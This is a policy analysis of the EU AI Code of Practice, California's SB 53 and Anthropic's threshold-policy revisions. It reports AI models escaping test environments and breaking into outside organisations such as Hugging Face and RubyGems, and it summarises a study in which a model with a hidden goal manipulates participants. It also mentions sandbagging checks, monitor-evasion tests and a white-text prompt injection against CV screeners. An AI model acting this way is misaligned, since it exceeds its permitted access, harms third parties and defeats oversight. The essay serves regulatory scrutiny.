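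Measure 7.2 requires something close to a safety case, with a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable and a description of the conditions under which that argument would fail. Under Measure 7.3, the report must compare the risks with and without safeguards and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Reading these samples might reveal that a model scored low because it refused to answer, not because it lacked the knowledge. Measure 7.1 requires an account of how the company intends the model to behave, including the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). Measure 7.6 normally requires the company to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

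### Who answers for the risk

Commitment 8 comes almost entirely from ordinary risk management. Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities, and a company that assigns them as follows will generally meet the measure.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or independent body | Questions how executives have managed the risk |
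| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products | The head of research manages the risks the chatbot creates |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products | The chief risk officer carries out the assessments |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar | Auditors check that the filters cover every route to the model |

Separating ownership of risk from monitoring is the most important part. A head of research usually wants to release the model, so someone with a different job should assess its dangers. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to one board member.

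The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) focuses on Measure 8.1 because it is the part of the commitment that most needs clarification. It interprets the measure through its wording, legal context and purpose, relates it to best practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a list of priorities and a detailed checklist. It also links Measure 8.1 to Measure 1.1, which requires companies to describe the division of responsibilities in their frameworks. The AI Office can therefore compare the written arrangement with what happened during a release.

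Measure 8.2 requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture", with indicators such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. The commitment would be a change for many developers, since most of the policies that SaferAI scored did not mention internal audit. But a company's own employees can hold all four responsibilities, and the company needs external assurance only "as appropriate".

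### Incident reports and public summaries

Companies must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The time limits in Measure 9.3 start when a company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
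| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably belong in the second row. The last two rows include harms that threshold policies don't usually cover. If a chatbot contributed to a user's suicide, its developer would have to report it within ten days, even if the developer had no tier for that kind of harm. The report must eventually include a root cause analysis, and the findings feed into the next risk assessment. Incident reports are thus one way to add harms that the company overlooked.

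Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. But under Measure 10.2, they publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". CSET criticises this because it limits public scrutiny. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

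### A chatbot that might help make a pathogen

Suppose a developer plans to release a new chatbot in the EU. The Code's list of risks that developers must assess includes biological weapons, so the developer has to assess that risk even if it thinks the danger is low. In the scenario it considers, a science graduate follows the chatbot's advice and releases a known pathogen.

The developer's staff and outside evaluators both test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. The chatbot scores 52% on laboratory troubleshooting. The developer's tier starts at 60%, but it applies a ten-point margin and so treats the tier as reached. At that tier, its framework requires misuse filters, account checks and stronger protection for the weights. The developer installs these safeguards, has testers attack them, and repeats the identification, analysis and acceptance steps. If the remaining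 risk meets its criteria, it can release the chatbot and send the AI Office its reasons. If the filters fail, it can fix them, or limit the chatbot to vetted users and assess that narrower release.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers many of the same steps for these weapons. It includes threat modelling, assessments against both the Critical and the lower Tracked Capability Levels, outside tests, and a check for deliberate underperformance.

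The procedure suits this risk because a company can test for skills that would-be attackers lack. Comparing two companies' results is harder. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and that they pay less consistent attention to programmes that give trusted users special access. A score of 52% at one company may therefore mean something quite different from the same score at another, and the AI Office would need the details of both tests to compare them.

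### The same chatbot and harmful manipulation

The developer must also assess whether its chatbot could help someone manipulate a population, for example before an election. Manipulation is a specified risk, so the developer has to use measurable tiers based on capabilities. It would need a test of how manipulative the model can be, and the best recent evidence suggests that a single score would not be enough.

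*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them then read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of changing or strengthening their view. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. Afterwards, participants stated their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

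The results depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject | Effect on people's opinions |
|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model changed opinions more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the versions |
| Investments | Both versions did better than the cards, and the manipulative version was better at strengthening existing views |
| Food supplements | The manipulative version reversed more people's views than the cards did; the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening them |

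Results also varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States. A developer that tested its chatbot only on British investors could place it in a lower tier than it would reach with Indian voters. By contrast, a browser attack that works in Britain also works in India.

It is also unclear what a tier should measure. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they didn't, yet the two versions did not differ detectably in how many people they persuaded. Counting manipulative replies would therefore be a poor way to measure how many minds the model could change. Counting changed minds would include people convinced by sound evidence, because the experiments couldn't fully separate them from people who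 were manipulated. The Code's definition doesn't resolve this, since it covers persuasion as well as deception.

These experiments have limits that no developer can easily overcome. The researchers could not ethically cause serious harm, so the stakes were small bonuses and invented charities. The study also covers only one model, so it can't show whether manipulation becomes more effective as capabilities improve, which is the assumption behind the tiers. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier work that found factual detail in replies increased persuasion more than model size did.

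Automated tests would be cheaper, but they also have problems. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and ran them on 18 models. To stop models from relying on remembered answers, they reworded the questions and placed them in simulated workplace situations. A reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of the new versions still tested the same harm, with questions about manipulation the least likely to do so. A model's score could therefore change because the rewording had changed what a question tested. The benchmarks also mainly measure how a model tends to behave, whereas a tier must be defined by what a model can do.

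A model's effect also depends on how many people use it. If the chatbot changes the vote of one in every 1,000 people who discuss an election with it, it changes 100 votes with 100,000 such users and 20,000 votes with 20 million. A tier based on capability alone would put both cases at the same level, because the capability is identical.

Measure 4.1 leaves some room for a solution, because tiers may also include propensities and risk estimates. The developer could place the chatbot in a tier if, in any country and subject tested, it changed significantly more decisions than written information did. The developer could also multiply the effect by the expected number of users. This approach would be measurable, but the tests would need thousands of participants for each major model, and the developer would still have to decide how many changed votes are acceptable.

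So far, Google DeepMind has only a Critical level for manipulation, without the lower Tracked level it has for weapons. OpenAI's published governance framework has no manipulation tiers. On a plain reading, Measure 4.1 requires signatories to have at least one, though the unredacted framework OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain tiers that the public version omits.

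## Whether the Code covers both kinds of risk

A developer that signs the Code must define tiers for harmful manipulation, even if manipulation is hard to measure, but may never have to define any for discrimination or privacy. Whether the Code reconciles the two kinds of rule therefore depends on how companies carry out its open-ended search for other risks, and on whether the AI Office checks their work.

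### From "selecting" risks to "identifying" them

The independent experts who chaired the drafting presented a third version in March 2025, four months before the final one. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have committed companies to "selecting" the systemic risks significant enough to assess further. The final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, commits them to "identifying" those risks through a structured process. The new verb is slightly stricter because it treats the list of risks as something a company can get wrong, rather than as the company's choice, so a regulator can tell the company that its list is wrong.

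The draft's preamble called for reading the whole Code in light of the AI Act's aims, including a high level of protection for fundamental rights. Under a narrower recital in the final chapter, companies and regulators should interpret each commitment "in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". Protecting fundamental rights is still an aim of the Act, so a lawyer could rely on it. But under the recital, someone who wants a company to test for discrimination first has to show that discrimination is a systemic risk.

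The final text treats the four specified risks and the rest differently at almost every step.

| Step | The four specified risks | Discrimination, privacy and other rights |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the risk | Compulsory | Compulsory, as examples to draw on when listing possible risks |
| Treat it as systemic | Compulsory | The company decides, using the Act's definition |
| Write scenarios, test the model and estimate the harm | Compulsory | Only if the company has found the risk systemic |
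| Set acceptance criteria | Tiers based on capabilities | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
| Hold back the model if the risk is unacceptable | Compulsory | Only if the company has found the risk systemic |

The second row matters most. If a company found discrimination to be a systemic risk, it would have to treat it as seriously as the risk from pathogens, up to withdrawing the model. Otherwise, it would not have to take any further steps on discrimination.

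The definition makes the second answer easy to reach, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Suppose a new model can work out a stranger's home address from a holiday photograph and a few public posts, and older models can't. This privacy risk grows with capability and would spread through every product built on the model, so there is a strong case for calling it systemic. The case is much weaker if a model repeats personal details from its training data, since small models can do that too, even though the victim might lose just as much privacy.

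Non-consensual intimate images are on the Code's list of examples, but much weaker models can produce them, so the images probably fail the same condition. xAI, whose chatbot Grok caused the outrage over such images in 2026, has signed the chapter that lists them. Legislators dealt with the problem by adding a ban to the Act itself. They agreed on the ban in May, before the AI Office could enforce the rules for model providers, so this isn't a fair test of the Code. But the ban does suggest that legislators did not expect the open-ended search to be enough.

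In their statement on the final text, the chairs of the Safety and Security chapter wrote that it had required "difficult trade-offs" and that they had faced "challenging legal constraints". They didn't specify the trade-offs or mention discrimination or privacy. They also asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Their main concern in that passage was the number of companies covered, because they feared that the Act's computing threshold would soon bring in hundreds of models, most of them well behind the best. That interpretation would also exclude most discrimination, which can occur without a frontier model.

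The AI Office has one way to press companies to consider more risks without changing the Code. When companies list possible risks, they must consider relevant information that the Office or its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts has published or sent them. If the panel published evidence that advanced models discriminate in a new way, for example by inferring a person's ethnicity from their writing style, a company would have to consider it. The company could still conclude that the risk wasn't systemic, but that conclusion would be harder to defend.

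### Who signed, and what outsiders can see

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the closest to a threshold policy. It did not sign the chapter on transparency, a property that trustworthy AI frameworks usually list, or the one on copyright, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties in both areas.

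Of the twelve companies whose threshold policies METR counted in 2025, seven have signed at least the Code's safety chapter. The other five (Meta, NVIDIA, Naver, G42 and Magic) are not on the list of signatories, and neither are Moonshot and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers. Names can take time to appear there, so a missing name doesn't prove that a company refused.

Outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether signatories take the open-ended search seriously, because the Code requires signatories to publish so little. The tiers in OpenAI's public governance framework cover three of the four specified risks and no others. One would expect this whether a company had searched carefully and found no other systemic risk or had barely searched. To tell the difference, outsiders would need a list of the risks each company considered and rejected, with reasons. A company could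 publish this list without helping attackers, since it could leave out test questions and security details.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

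The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as a first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

It first used those powers on 24 August, when the AI Office sent requests for information. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Companies whose models carry systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the requests focused on security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The Commission separately pressed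 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also lists copyright among the subjects of the requests.

The Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after a series of escapes from test environments. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found them insufficient. According to Soares, OpenAI had also failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

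Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any case over these incidents will have to address the Act's exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Commission told Tech Policy Press that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told the same outlet that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products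 on the market, and that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers over unreleased models.

The Commission's position fits the purpose of the rules better, because a model that attacks outside companies does the same damage whether or not the model is for sale. The exemption may also be harder to claim for the Hugging Face incident than for one that involved only unreleased models. One of the two OpenAI models that broke out was Sol, the company's flagship at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). But courts have not settled the point, so it is uncertain how far the AI Office can go even on cyberattacks and loss of control, two of the risks the Code specifies.

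### What four months can show

It is too early to conclude much from the lack of fines. For comparison, the main duties for large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, although platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission started asking questions.

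The subjects of the requests are more informative. Some requests concern security, outside testing and escaped agents, which threshold policies usually cover. Others concern training-data summaries and copyright, which they usually don't, but these fall under duties that apply to all general-purpose models, not under the search for systemic risks. No reported request concerns discrimination or privacy. This may reflect the timing, since AI agents had just broken into several companies and any regulator would have started with those break-ins. When enforcement began, the European Commission listed "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four specified risks as examples of what providers of the most advanced models must address. If it asked companies for their lists of rejected risks, that would show it was serious about including fundamental rights.

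This work takes staff, and Stan reports that the unit evaluating models has 36. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40. The chapter's chairs had backed a target of 100 for the AI safety unit and 200 for everyone implementing the Act. If only five to 15 companies have models with systemic risk, as the chairs assumed, 36 people would mean roughly two to seven per company. That may be enough to check how each company tested for weapons and hacking, but it leaves little time to question a company's judgement that some other risk isn't systemic, especially if the number of models grows as the chairs feared.

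### Three readings of the Code

The Code can be read as combining the two approaches, but fundamental rights get the full procedure only if a company volunteers to apply it, which brings extra cost and legal exposure. The best evidence for a combination is that once a company identifies a risk to these rights as systemic, the risk is subject to tests, acceptance criteria and outside evaluation, and can stop a release. Trustworthy AI frameworks rarely go that far. Companies must also report serious breaches of fundamental rights whether or not they foresaw the risk. The case would be much stronger if a company set acceptance criteria for discrimination, or if the AI Office rejected a Model Report for lacking them.

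A more sceptical view is that the Code is a threshold policy with trustworthy AI wording. The compulsory list, the definition of systemic risk and the first requests for information all fit this view. It fairly describes how the chapter selects risks, but it understates the rest. Companies' own policies seldom cover manipulation, and they don't oblige anyone to report a user's suicide to a regulator. The wording also has some practical use, because a regulator can ask a company why it left out a risk that the Code lists by name. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that when the company dropped persuasion from its own framework.

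I think the design is best explained as a division of labour, in which the Safety and Security chapter covers a few extreme risks from models, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems cover accuracy, fairness and human oversight in particular uses. A recital supports this by stating that the chapter is relevant only for providers of models with systemic risk, not for AI systems. The third draft also linked the two halves through documentation, which model developers would write for the firms that build on their models and for authorities that need to check a high-risk system whose vendor did not make the underlying model. The vendor of the hiring tool could then use this documentation when testing the tool's rankings for bias.

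Only half of this arrangement is in effect. The AI Office could enforce the model rules from August 2026, but the duties for hiring tools have been postponed until December 2027. For those 16 months, the developer of a hiring tool's underlying model must assess whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. But the Act doesn't require the tool's vendor to check whether the tool ranks women low, even though the vendor receives documents that might help it test for bias. Discrimination law still applies, but a rejected applicant usually has to suspect the software before she can complain about it.

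National authorities, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, were also behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact points for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The postponement gives the others time to catch up, but it also eases the pressure on them.

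The two halves would leave some harms only partly covered even if both were in force. A general chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal user isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring tools and credit scoring. The Code lists public mental health among its examples, but the developer can decide that the risk isn't systemic. Neither set of rules would then require the developer to test those conversations before release, though the Code would require it to report a death within ten days.

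## How each approach holds up as AI changes

Trustworthy AI frameworks and capability-threshold policies both go out of date as AI changes, though different parts of them do. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose AI models before passing it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its threshold policy in less than three years.

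### Lasting words and ageing tests

The requirements that the EU's expert group wrote in 2019 can apply to a 2026 chatbot without rewriting, because words like "robust" and "fair" don't refer to a particular technology. The tests for those requirements go out of date sooner. A 2019 robustness test for CV-ranking software might have checked whether a typing error or an odd layout changed an applicant's rank. If the vendor has since rebuilt the software on a language model, an applicant can hide an instruction in white text telling the model to rank their CV first. The software could pass the old test and still follow that instruction. The robustness requirement still covers this failure, but until somebody notices the new attack and writes a test for it, the vendor can keep reporting good results.

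### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The seemingly neutral term "intended purpose" assumed that an AI system is built for a particular use. Under the 2021 proposal, a provider's duties depended on the purpose of its system, which suits software built to rank job applicants. But the provider of a chatbot that writes poems, code and interview questions could truthfully say that it had no high-risk purpose in mind. A small firm that turned the chatbot into a hiring tool would then have taken on the duties without being able to inspect or retrain the model.

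National governments had seen part of this problem before ChatGPT made it widely known. On 6 December 2022, six days after its release, they adopted a position that proposed extending the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. The European Parliament's June 2023 position included separate duties for "foundation models", regardless of use. France, Germany and Italy then argued for self-regulation instead. The December 2023 deal gave general-purpose models their own chapter, with documentation duties for nearly all of them and risk management duties for those with systemic risk.

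Those duties began in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. Legislators fixed the Act by adding a chapter and left Articles 9 to 15 dependent on intended purpose, so vendors of hiring tools kept much the same requirements to work towards. The new chapter may also contain an assumption that is becoming outdated. It was written mainly for models that companies put on the market, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing.

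### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's change log lists nine versions, five of them dated between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The table shows some of the main changes since 2023, except those to the research threshold.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect on the company's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate and adapt without human help became a "checkpoint", not a threshold | At the level first chosen, it did not call for stronger safeguards | Reaching it leads to more testing and faster preparation, but not automatically to stronger safeguards |
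| October 2024 | A case that the model is far enough below each threshold replaced fixed tests | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too strict | The company has to make the case, but no longer against a test set in advance |
| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level's tests before reaching that level | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | It has to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards |
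| May 2025 | Security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks were the likelier route to misuse | Looser |
| February 2026 | Arguments for safety replaced lists of controls for future levels | The lists were "overly rigid" | More freedom to choose safeguards |
| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews | None given in the log | Stricter |
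| July 2026 | The company must disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report | Its previous report already did so | Stricter |

When Anthropic released the October 2024 version of its policy, it admitted four shortfalls in following the previous version. It had finished a round of tests three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy required between a model and the next threshold. Anthropic judged the added risk to be minimal in every case. In three of the four cases, it responded partly by changing the rule. For example, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

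One can call this learning, since Anthropic wrote the first policy before anybody had tried to follow one. It then found that a three-month schedule led to rushed tests and that nobody could confidently measure a sixfold buffer. Keeping those rules would have taken staff time without making anyone safer. A critic would answer that outsiders could at least ask whether the company had met a three-month deadline or a sixfold buffer. They can't easily check whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold, and the company decides what that means.

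The timing of a revision does not settle which interpretation is right, because a company learns most about a threshold as a model approaches it, which is also when its requirements become burdensome. The insider exclusion took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter security standard. Anthropic's staff may have worked out only then whom the standard had to stop, or they may have found that they could not stop insiders in time. The stated reason is also incomplete. Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, but a single insider who published the weights would make one available to them.

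A more useful test is what Anthropic took on in exchange for each change. It added a threshold for AI research when it demoted the one for replication, and it accepted the burden of showing that a model was safe when it dropped fixed tests. Both changes look mostly like learning. The insider exclusion came with no new duty, so it was a loosening even if the reasoning was sound. The February 2026 rewrite is mixed, since Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause but committed to regular Risk Reports.

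### Five attempts at one threshold

Anthropic has had more trouble with automated research than with any other threshold.

| Version | What would count |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling |
| February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
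| April 2026 | A doubling of progress in overall capabilities, not of researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | A doubling that is likely to lead to further acceleration; steady progress does not count |

Anthropic described the April change as a clarification, but the two readings of the February text differ greatly. If progress grows with the square root of research effort, doubling every researcher's productivity would speed up progress by only 41%, and productivity would have to quadruple for progress to double. A reader who took the threshold to mean productivity would have expected Anthropic to reach it much sooner.

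These revisions also show that the research threshold is hard to define. Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed the old threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In July it wrote that the new one "has proven difficult to operationalize". More data has not removed the difficulty. METR saw extensive internal evidence in October and wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

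California may soon need its own definition of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for new state powers, including one to cap it. A legislature would probably need at least a session to correct a bad definition, while a company can do so in weeks. Developers would also have a legal interest in keeping the old wording.

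The tests for threshold policies also become less useful as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releases partly by showing upper bounds on a model's risk, which requires tests the model can still fail. It suggests moving towards unsolved problems. That may work in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but a new answer in virology may take months of laboratory work to check.

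### Ten to the twenty-fifth or twenty-sixth

Compute thresholds are the most precise rules in this field and may be going out of date the fastest. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10^26.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. SB 53 also counts those stages, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence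 Act* (2025) explains, so the figure can be fairly compared with the law's compute threshold. A recital of the AI Act also mentions compute used to generate synthetic training data, which could make a model's total higher in Europe than in California.

The table applies both laws to three invented models.

| Training operations | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 | No presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission can designate the model | Not a frontier model |
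| 5 × 10^25 | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 3 × 10^26 | Presumed to have systemic risk | Frontier model |

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore belong in one of the first two rows. Kaplan's statement does not show which row, because "under 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 9 × 10^24.

Anthropic itself very probably remains covered in California. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties to "large frontier developers", which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes as companies that have trained, or begun to train, at least one frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" doesn't rule out the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. But the law's duties for each new frontier model, such as publishing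 a transparency report at release, would not apply to a Claude model below that threshold, however capable it was.

A developer that kept every model below 10^26 would not be covered by SB 53 at all. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that a company might in future stay at the frontier without crossing that threshold, even with no limit on the pace of its research. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, so it would have the same gap.

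Orrick says SB 53's drafters had a different concern, that as computing improved and investment grew, more models would cross the threshold and the law would cover companies well behind the leaders. Both errors can occur together, since a wasteful developer could use more than 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model while an efficient one trains the best model in the world with fewer.

Anthropic has called since June 2026 for lowering the American threshold to 10^25 operations, according to 机器之心. This would cover more of Anthropic's own models, so the company is not simply arguing for lighter duties. The change would also help only temporarily. If better training methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that now takes 10^26 operations would take 10^25 in about 2.1 years. If they cut it to a sixth each year, this would happen in about 15 months.

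The AI Act and SB 53 differ more in how officials can update their thresholds than in the thresholds themselves. The AI Act covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and exceeding 10^25 only creates a presumption that a model qualifies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, including after a warning from its Scientific Panel, and can change the threshold without a new law. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't qualify. SB 53 uses the threshold itself to define which models it covers. The state's Department of Technology must review whether that definition still covers models "at the frontier" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). It must send recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that (California Agency Reports, *Report Section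 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), but the legislature can ignore them.

### Replacing compute with another number

A better proxy might last longer. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. 机器之心 reproduces figures for OpenAI's models from his article. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

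| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a pretraining loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect o3's gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers aren't paying for low pretraining loss. A limit could also push developers towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. His evidence for that is preliminary. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in alignment tests, but the best-behaved one also showed the most awareness of being tested.

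He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures makes a limit harder to game. Somebody would still have to decide what to do when the measures conflict, as loss and capability do for o3.

### Does vagueness make a rule last?

It is tempting to conclude that precise rules age and vague ones last. The record is less tidy.

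| Rule | First written | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A selection rate of at least 80% of the highest group's | 1978 | Works on AI rankings as it did on paper tests |
| Duties that follow from "intended purpose" | 2021 | Needed a separate chapter for general-purpose models |
| Testing every three months, with a sixfold buffer | 2023 | Anthropic replaced both within 13 months |
| More than 10^26 operations | 2025 in SB 53 | Some frontier models were below it a year later |

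The four-fifths guideline is as precise as any compute threshold and has lasted 48 years. Federal officials may soon rescind it, but not because software made it unusable. It has lasted because it measures a result that every selection method produces, the share of each group selected. The buffer and the compute thresholds measure aspects of how developers build or test models, which keeps changing.

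Vague wording has not always lasted either. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons relied on the phrase "significantly help" until May 2026, when the company rewrote the threshold to more closely match the threat it was worried about. The AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy may never need rewriting, but only because standards bodies have to define what it means, and their standards will become outdated instead.

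A rule lasts longer if it specifies an outcome and leaves open how to test for it. Regulators can measure some outcomes directly, for example by counting shortlisted applicants every week, but nobody can wait for several epidemics to find out whether a limit on epidemics is working. For rare disasters, a developer needs substitutes such as test scores, which will keep going out of date.

Legislators can also write a law around the wrong outcome. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. This is probably because the statute counts losing control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. That definition is precise and names no technology, but within a year it failed to cover the first major case. In August, OpenAI itself called for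 the law to be amended, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the underlying problem as an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while officials check their claims. This keeps the methods flexible, but companies can also choose easier ones.

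The AI Act combines a capability standard, a provisional number and a power to designate models. This is a better design for deciding which models to cover, because officials can replace the number without reopening debate about the rule's purpose. But a standard that refers to "the most advanced" models rises with the frontier, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will be no less dangerous in 2028, when it may be far behind. California's legislators recognised this in SB 53. A finding in ETO AGORA's copy of the law anticipates that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation. A rule meant to prevent epidemics would need at least one fixed level of danger as well as a moving definition of the frontier.

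Open tests also need some protection against being loosened without notice. When a developer replaces a test, it could run both the old and new versions for at least one release and publish the results of each. If a model exceeded the old limit but fell below the new one, outsiders would know that the change had relaxed a duty and could ask why. Running both would take little extra work if the tests are automated. It would not help if the old test is so easy that every new model passes it. In that case, the developer would have to justify the new limit from the threat model.
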